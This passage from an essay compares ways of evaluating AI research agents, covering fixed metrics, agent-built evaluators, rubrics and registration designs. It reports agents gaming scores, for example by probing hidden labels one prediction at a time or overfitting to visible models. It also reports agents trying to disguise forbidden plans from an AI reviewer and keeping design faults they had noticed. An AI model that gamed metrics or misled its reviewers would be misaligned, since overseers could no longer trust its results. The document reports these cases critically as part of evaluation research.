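Despite its name, the naive sample used as the baseline reflects a good deal of human judgment about what to measure. People chose 16 sources of questions, screened more than 21,000 questions, set a quota for each source and adapted the graders. Only the draw within each source was random, so the agents were competing with human judgment as well as with chance.

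Random sampling is also hard to beat in general. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from at most 50 of its questions. When the new models resembled ones already tested, the more sophisticated methods helped, mostly by learning how scores on the sample relate to scores on the whole benchmark. Choosing the questions carefully added very little. When the new models were better than any already tested, no earlier method consistently beat the average score on a random sample, and a method they introduced did so only modestly. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports much the same pattern for stronger models.

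The agents in EvalResearchBench had even less opportunity to learn which questions are informative, because they could test only four models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) suggests that the small number of models matters. Its method, which stays close to random selection, has its largest advantage when data from only a few models are available, and methods that learn from past results catch up as the number of models grows.

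### Faults in the frozen evaluators

Grok 4.7 grouped its questions by which of three visible models had answered them correctly, then searched for weights that reproduced those models' known ranking. As a result, six of its 20 co-work questions carried 94% of the weight, and three of the strongest models scored 100%. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the results from the same answers with equal weights, the overall concordance score rose from 22 to 37, far above any other agent's, while pairwise agreement barely changed. Grok 4.7's questions were better than its original score suggested, and fitting the weights to too few models had lowered that score.

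DeepSeek V4 Pro designed its questions so that a program could mark them cheaply. One asks how many letters a text contains but also supplies the answer. Most models got nearly everything right on its coding and co-work questions, so the scores were little help in telling which model was better. Claude Fable 5's questions called for such long answers that the evaluator used up the $120 budget for the final assessment after producing 20 of the 39 required scores, so the table omits this model.

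GPT-6 Astra's fault is the most interesting because it improved the evaluator's predictions. The evaluator includes eight spreadsheet tasks, and in 46 of 96 attempts the model being tested ran out of space before giving a final answer. Removing these tasks lowers the co-work concordance score by 32 points and pairwise agreement by 13, even though a reviewer would probably call them broken. The tasks may partly measure whether a model can finish within a limit, which happens to predict its performance on the co-work benchmarks.

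The agents also fixed many faults before freezing. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra saw a model lose a mark for leaving out a statistic, noticed that the question had never asked for it, and rewrote the question. It also loosened a grader that accepted only one design for a task with several good solutions.

Price was a poor guide to quality. Grok 4.7's evaluator ordered more pairs correctly than Claude Fable 5.1's. Running its 107 questions on all the models cost $8.63, while running Claude Fable 5.1's 110 questions cost $109.41.

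### A free choice with an objective score

EvalResearchBench offers a third option besides fixing the metric in advance and having a judge grade the agent's choice. The agent can measure the models however it likes, and its score depends only on how accurate its measure's predictions are. Neither an unusual design nor a persuasive justification affects the score by itself, whereas SCOPE can penalize a design for being unusual.

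Scoring a metric by how well it predicts can contradict reasonable opinions about its design. Kimi K3 found that its coding questions were too easy and added five hard ones, which most reviewers would have approved of. This improved the concordance score but slightly lowered pairwise agreement, and both changes were modest compared with the effects of removing questions at random. A reviewer might also have told GPT-6 Astra to drop its spreadsheet tasks, which would have made its predictions much worse.

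The spreadsheet tasks also show a weakness of the approach. A measure can predict well for a reason unrelated to the ability in question, and its predictions may fail when that reason no longer applies, for example if developers give their models more room to answer. Good prediction on 13 models is therefore fairly weak evidence of construct validity.

### Other tests that score measures by their consequences

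The most similar work is *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It gives agents 16 hours to write about 50 new questions and a grading program, which together are meant to reproduce the ranking of ten models on a single coding benchmark. Five agents each did this for two benchmarks, producing ten evaluators. The best ordered 69% of model pairs correctly, and five ordered fewer than half correctly. Ties count as errors, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Some of these agents used older models than those in EvalResearchBench, and all had to write new questions instead of reusing public ones.

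One of these runs shows why it matters to collect new answers after the freeze. DeepSeek V4 Flash found nine questions on which the visible models' scores happened to agree with the benchmark, then added 31 on which those models all scored the same to reach the required minimum of 40. On the answers it had collected, the evaluator ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly. When Zhu and colleagues asked the same models the same questions again, the figure fell to 55%, and for pairs that included an unseen model it was 32%. The agent had noted that relying on such a narrow core of questions was a weakness, but kept it because every broader set lowered the visible score. The agents in the shadow evaluations also named the faults in their designs and left them in place.

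Another of Zhu and colleagues' agents, GPT-5.4, wrote sensible questions with reference answers but never connected some of the questions to its grading program. Every model got 0.1 on those questions whatever it answered, a flaw that someone reading only the questions would not have noticed.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests only graders. An agent reads a task and writes a program that must accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. Yin and colleagues then freeze the program and run it on hidden solutions whose correct verdicts they know. There are 4,993 of these solutions across 222 tasks. The main score is the percentage of valid solutions accepted plus the percentage of invalid ones rejected, minus 100, so a program that always gives the same verdict gets zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 62, the highest of the 19 models in the main comparison.

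All 19 were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected 95% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of the valid ones. In many cases the agent had assumed that a solution must take a particular form and had tested its program only on solutions in that form. An agent that does this would judge open-choice research poorly, because good answers there often look different from the expected one.

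These tests are needed because a model that is good at answering questions may not be good at writing them. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models write about 16,700 questions in subjects such as medicine and mathematics, then checked how many were faulty and how well the rest separated strong models from weak ones. Skill at writing questions correlated at only about 0.37 with skill at answering them. At most eight models did both, so the figure is very uncertain, but it doesn't support the assumption that good execution implies good choices.

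### The need for a trusted target

All of this depends on scores or verdicts that the designers already trust. EvalResearchBench evaluates an agent's measures by comparing them with benchmarks that people built, so it tests whether an agent can approximate existing measures using fewer resources. It can't test whether an agent could invent a measure for something nobody has measured before, as the Personas agent in the shadow evaluations had to do when it needed a metric for cheerfulness.

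The targets can also be wrong. Before building VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues audited the benchmarks they planned to draw on and dropped all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because its software counted skipped tests as passes. A version of Terminal-Bench is one of EvalResearchBench's sealed targets. It isn't clear whether this fault affects the published scores used there, but if it does, an evaluator would lose points for measuring the models more accurately.

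Human ratings can serve as the target where no benchmark exists. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates possible criteria for a task such as travel planning, adds existing metrics, and weights them to predict what people liked, using fewer than 100 ratings. With the better of two underlying models, its metrics correlated more closely with human ratings than the alternatives did on all five main tasks. The correlations were still modest, between 0.15 and 0.38, where 1 would mean ranking outputs exactly as people did.

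Ryan and colleagues also use two checks that need no ratings of the outputs. They make an output worse and see whether the metric falls. They also rephrase an output without changing its quality and see whether the metric stays the same. The Personas agent's word-list metric might well have failed the second check, since replacing "wonderful" with a synonym not on the list would lower the score without making the text less cheerful.

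A designer can also test a measure by creating the difference it is supposed to detect. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a tool from Anthropic that generates tests for a behaviour its user describes, reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. A new measure of cheerfulness could be tested the same way, by training one model to be cheerful and another not to be. If the measure separated the two, it would be able to detect an obvious difference but might still miss a subtle one.

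Even an accurate measure may fail once someone starts optimising for it. Zhang and colleagues want evaluators that can guide self-improving systems, but they test these evaluators only on models that nobody has trained to score well on them. Research on reward functions, the formulas that a learning program tries to maximise, includes that kind of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions and a simulated robot learns from each one. In one round, a model wrote eight functions for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but the trained arms' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

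The benchmark's own scoring formulas, which served as the trusted target, also had flaws. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 trained robots earned at least three quarters of the available score. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged that all nine moved unnaturally. The researchers also wrote simple programs that made the robot hop backwards or rock on the spot, and these earned similar scores.

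## Which approach better measures research ability: the arguments

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the paper that introduced shadow evaluations, criticizes fixed metrics but calls automatically scored tests "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale".

Fixed metrics and baselines also allow very precise comparisons. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested how much an agent's strategy for choosing its next experiment matters. They ran six strategies three times each on 18 machine learning tasks, keeping the language model, code editor, metrics and baselines the same. They scored each strategy by how far it improved on the baseline, as a share of the metric's full range. The simplest strategy, which keeps a change only if the score goes up, averaged 0.192, while an elaborate one that explores a branching tree of experiments averaged 0.193. Nobody could have discovered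 that the added complexity made almost no difference if each agent had picked its own metric.

The two strategies reached nearly the same score, but the simple one made most of its gains early, while the tree search made more of its gains late. With half the budget, the simple strategy would probably have scored higher. Zou and colleagues could see this only because they also recorded twelve measures of how each agent searched.

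### Research that improves a known number

Much useful research consists of improving a number that people already care about, and agents have become good at some of it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety research. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. As a stand-in, a weak model labels the training data for a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the stronger model to perform as if the labels had been correct. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

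PGR = (method's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

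In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

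closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. One that closes half the gap on all three gets 50% on both measures, so an agent gains nothing by giving up on a difficult benchmark.

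According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour in conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. These researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

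Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't see their results and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Averages also exaggerate the difference. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one.

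### Who chose the number

Defenders of open-choice tasks can reply that people had already formulated the problem in both studies. Wen and colleagues defined the measure, chose the two models, built the datasets and tuned the baselines. Chen and colleagues picked the failures, the benchmarks and the formula for combining them. They also inspected about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark by hand and chose models with room to improve. Both teams acknowledge this. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour in which "a human chooses or builds the benchmarks" and agents search for methods. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to become "designing evals", which mostly means choosing metrics and data.

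The human choices affected whether the gains generalised. Chen and colleagues found that the results did not generalise when agents had only one benchmark to improve, so part of the credit for the successful methods belongs to whoever decided to use several benchmarks.

Other human choices were weaker. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". But the capability check rejected a method only if the new model scored below the original by more than sampling error could explain. With a few hundred questions, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten passed. Setting a metric in advance stops the agent from moving the threshold, but it doesn't correct a threshold that is too lenient.

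In the weak-to-strong study, the agents' best method transferred from the chat data where they had found it to mathematics and coding data, but a second method failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on a production-scale model, it gained half a point, which was within the noise.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics data, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. They learned some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

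Even so, agents may need people less than this suggests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played" in the weak-to-strong study. His claim overlooks the choice of measure, but Chen and colleagues did test the role he had in mind in the August study. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. Agents can apparently pick a good direction when they can use a benchmark to rule out bad ones quickly.

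### What a fixed score leaves out

Other designers of open-choice tests share *InquiTree*'s complaint that a preset goal turns an agent into a technician. *FIRE-Bench* says a single performance metric gives "a limited view of an agent's scientific reasoning process". Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent can't pick good hypotheses, work out which evidence would be decisive or abandon a failed approach just by raising a score step by step.

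Leaving out the choice of metrics and baselines would matter less if agents that do well on fixed metrics also did well on open questions. The fixed-metric test, which takes fewer resources to run, could then substitute for the open-ended one. Nobody seems to have tested many agents on both kinds of task and correlated the scores, so the evidence is indirect.

Some of the best evidence comes from two studies that used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026, it beat the ideas of experienced researchers in the alignment study. The same month, Kirgis and colleagues reported that expert reviewers in their shadow evaluations had clearly rejected two papers it wrote. The tasks and the software around the model differed, so the lack of a given metric in the shadow evaluations may not explain the whole difference. But that explanation is consistent with how the agents worked. In the alignment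 study they received a score after each attempt and could be wrong more than a hundred times and still succeed, whereas in the shadow evaluations they had to work out for themselves what a disappointing result meant.

A high score on fixed metrics doesn't guarantee good open-ended research, but the agent with the higher score may still usually be the better researcher. Hong and colleagues found a gap on hand-graded work between two models with similar benchmark scores. They offer two reasons for such gaps: benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Both reasons would apply to research benchmarks, but two models are far too few to estimate how well benchmark scores correlate with hand-graded performance.

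### Is a rubric any different?

A defender of fixed metrics can answer that grading the agent's choices still requires a fixed standard, because somebody has to decide in advance what a good choice looks like. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) reviews recent tests that aim to be open-ended and observes that grading "still references predefined task success, an expert analysis, or the source paper's findings".

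A rubric can leave an agent much more room to choose its methods than a metric can. Many experimental designs could satisfy "compare the method with a strong, tuned alternative", whereas "beat 0.61 on F1" accepts only one kind of success. Test designers can also specify more than one right answer. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), describes a data-analysis test called BLADE, which compares an agent's choice of variables, data transformations and statistical models with several alternatives that experts consider defensible. This should penalize unconventional choices less than grading against a single published paper does.

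It can't remove the penalty, because experts won't think of everything. The survey also covers a test in which systems build tables comparing scientific papers. People found the systems' columns that weren't in the reference tables about as useful as the ones that were, but a score for matching the reference gives no credit for the extra columns.

A second objection is that an agent can earn a good grade with a misleading justification. In the August study, agents had to submit a written proposal and their code to an AI reviewer, which checked them for rule violations. Chen and colleagues caught eight attempts to disguise a forbidden plan. One agent that wanted to imitate a benchmark's questions reasoned, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". Eight cases among 1,601 methods is a low rate, and none of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. But these agents still needed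 a good benchmark score after passing review. An agent graded only on its justification would have more to gain from a misleading one. The researchers caught the attempts by reading the agents' private reasoning, which a grader of written plans may not have.

An honest judge can also favour the wrong things. The survey cites MLRC-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research competitions, where the correlation between how novel a method seemed and how well it performed was −0.06. Zhang and colleagues point out that the novelty ratings could still be accurate, since a new idea needn't work. But a test that rewarded novelty would have rewarded something almost unrelated to performance.

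In safety research, a judge's errors could be dangerous. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this work could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent deliberately sabotages anything. Chen and colleagues use a similar concern to defend measurable tasks, which rely on a benchmark instead of a fallible person to test whether a fix works. They admit that this defence doesn't cover failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, because agents then have nothing to improve.

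### How much research comes down to a known number

Kirgis and colleagues see their own method as complementary to the others. They hope researchers will use all three methods (fixed-metric tests, blind peer review and shadow evaluations), and expect that the three might give different pictures of how fast AI is progressing. They say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-specified numbers.

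Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards the view that agents will speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, without causing explosive progress. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If the measurable part of research becomes a hundred times faster, the overall speed-up S is about 2 when that part is half of the work and about 9 when it is 90%. Fixed-metric scores could therefore be very informative about the future of AI research or only slightly so, depending on that fraction, which nobody has measured.

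The fraction of research that is measurable also changes, because each new benchmark makes some open-ended research measurable. Deception, for example, was hard to work on automatically until people built benchmarks for it. Building a good benchmark involves formulating the problem, so progress on measurable tasks may depend on the skill that fixed-metric tests leave out.

### Letting agents choose the question too

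Most open-choice tests still supply the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let the agent choose that too. Fujimura told an agent running on GPT-6.1-Sol only to start from a recent technology and look for societal problems it could study with open data. The agent had to write at least a dozen candidate questions, screen them for known faults, such as an answer that follows from the definitions, and pick one. A second model criticised the top five before the agent chose, and a third reran and reviewed the finished study. Fujimura reported all five runs, not just the best.

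The agents wrote 77 candidate questions and finished all five papers without research advice from a person, but their choices overlapped. AlphaEarth, a satellite dataset, appeared in every run's list of technologies, and four of the five papers used it. The questions also depended heavily on the instructions. During development, the agents wrote questions about computer systems until a sentence about societal problems replaced "computer science" in the instructions. After that, 14 of 15 questions were societal, though other instructions had changed too.

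The critic never changed the agent's question, but in every run it changed the comparison or the measure. In a study of Swiss crops, the agent had planned to calibrate and check its estimates against the same computer-generated map, so errors in the map would have gone unnoticed. After the criticism, it used farmers' declarations instead. In a study of wetlands, the critic got the agent to ask whether satellite data added anything to a strong baseline of terrain and water records. Choosing a question and choosing a fair comparison therefore look like separate skills, and an agent that can do the first may still need help with the second.

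The wetland study also shows why it helps to have the agent's plan on record. Before it saw any results, the agent had written a rule for interpreting its control experiments. The controls used scrambled satellite data and produced changes as large as the real data did, but the draft's abstract reported the improvement without applying the rule. The reviewer noticed, and the final paper says that the study did not establish an improvement. In the crop study, the agent's method reduced the error, but predicting no change had an even lower error, much like the do-nothing program in the fraud example.

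Two other AI models reviewed the final papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with low marks for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly have predicted the main answer from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter. That may well be right, but no person had yet evaluated the papers, and AI reviews are weak evidence of which questions matter.

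### Three agents, three rankings

A test could score both an agent's choice of metric and baseline and its final result. Each agent would register its choices before running anything, and experts would grade them. The designers would then score every agent's final model on one hidden metric. Parts of this design already exist. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method in a short paper that nobody could change once results came in, and *Into the Unknown* uses separate rubrics for a study's direction and its integrity.

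Suppose three agents have to build a better detector for the fraud data, which has 50 frauds among 1,000 payments. An agent can work out from the bank's records in the task folder that a missed fraud costs five times as much as a false alarm. The hidden metric is the total cost, 5 × missed frauds + false alarms. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
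| Registered metric | Total cost | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Registered baseline | Tuned simple method | Tuned simple method | Always "negative" |
| Experts' grade for the registration | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Frauds found | 38 | 30 | 42 |
| False alarms | 30 | 6 | 32 |
| Improvement the agent reports | 14% (cost falls from 105 to 90) | 42% (errors fall from 45 to 26) | 20% (errors fall from 50 to 40) |
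| Hidden metric (lower is better) | 90 | 106 | 72 |

The experts rank the agents A, B, C. The order is B, C, A according to the agents' own reports and C, A, B according to the hidden metric.

Agent A understood the problem but built a mediocre detector. Agent C built the best detector, although the bank would have learned very little from the comparison C had planned. Agent B truthfully reports the largest improvement, but its detector costs the bank 106, while the tuned simple method costs 105, so someone who read only B's paper would replace a working system with one that is no better.

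If each agent gets three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, all three tie at six points. Counting one of the rankings twice breaks the tie in favour of whichever agent came first in it, so the designer's choice of weights decides the winner. Leaving out the agents' own reports seems sensible and puts A ahead of C by five points to four, but the bank would still lose less money with C's detector.

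Separate scores are more useful because people want agents for different jobs. A research team that needs help planning experiments should prefer A, while a company that has already worked out its costs and baseline should prefer C. The difference between B's reported gain and its hidden score is also worth publishing because it measures how much B's choice of metric would mislead a reader.

The design has practical problems. Experts often disagree about plans, so several would have to grade each registration. Each agent would also need more than one run. Good researchers revise their comparisons when they learn something, so the rules would have to allow dated amendments, with reasons the experts can grade. Fujimura made such an amendment in the study's own evaluation, deciding to count a pilot run after seeing three later results, and disclosed it as a deviation from the registered plan.

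A capable agent must also be able to infer the hidden metric from the task. If the bank's records had not included costs, A's choice would have been a lucky guess and B's would have been a reasonable default. Many questions also have no single metric that could be hidden and used to score every agent. Two agents asked why a model fails on certain payments might run entirely different experiments. The designers could grade the agents' registrations, but they would again need experts to judge the findings.
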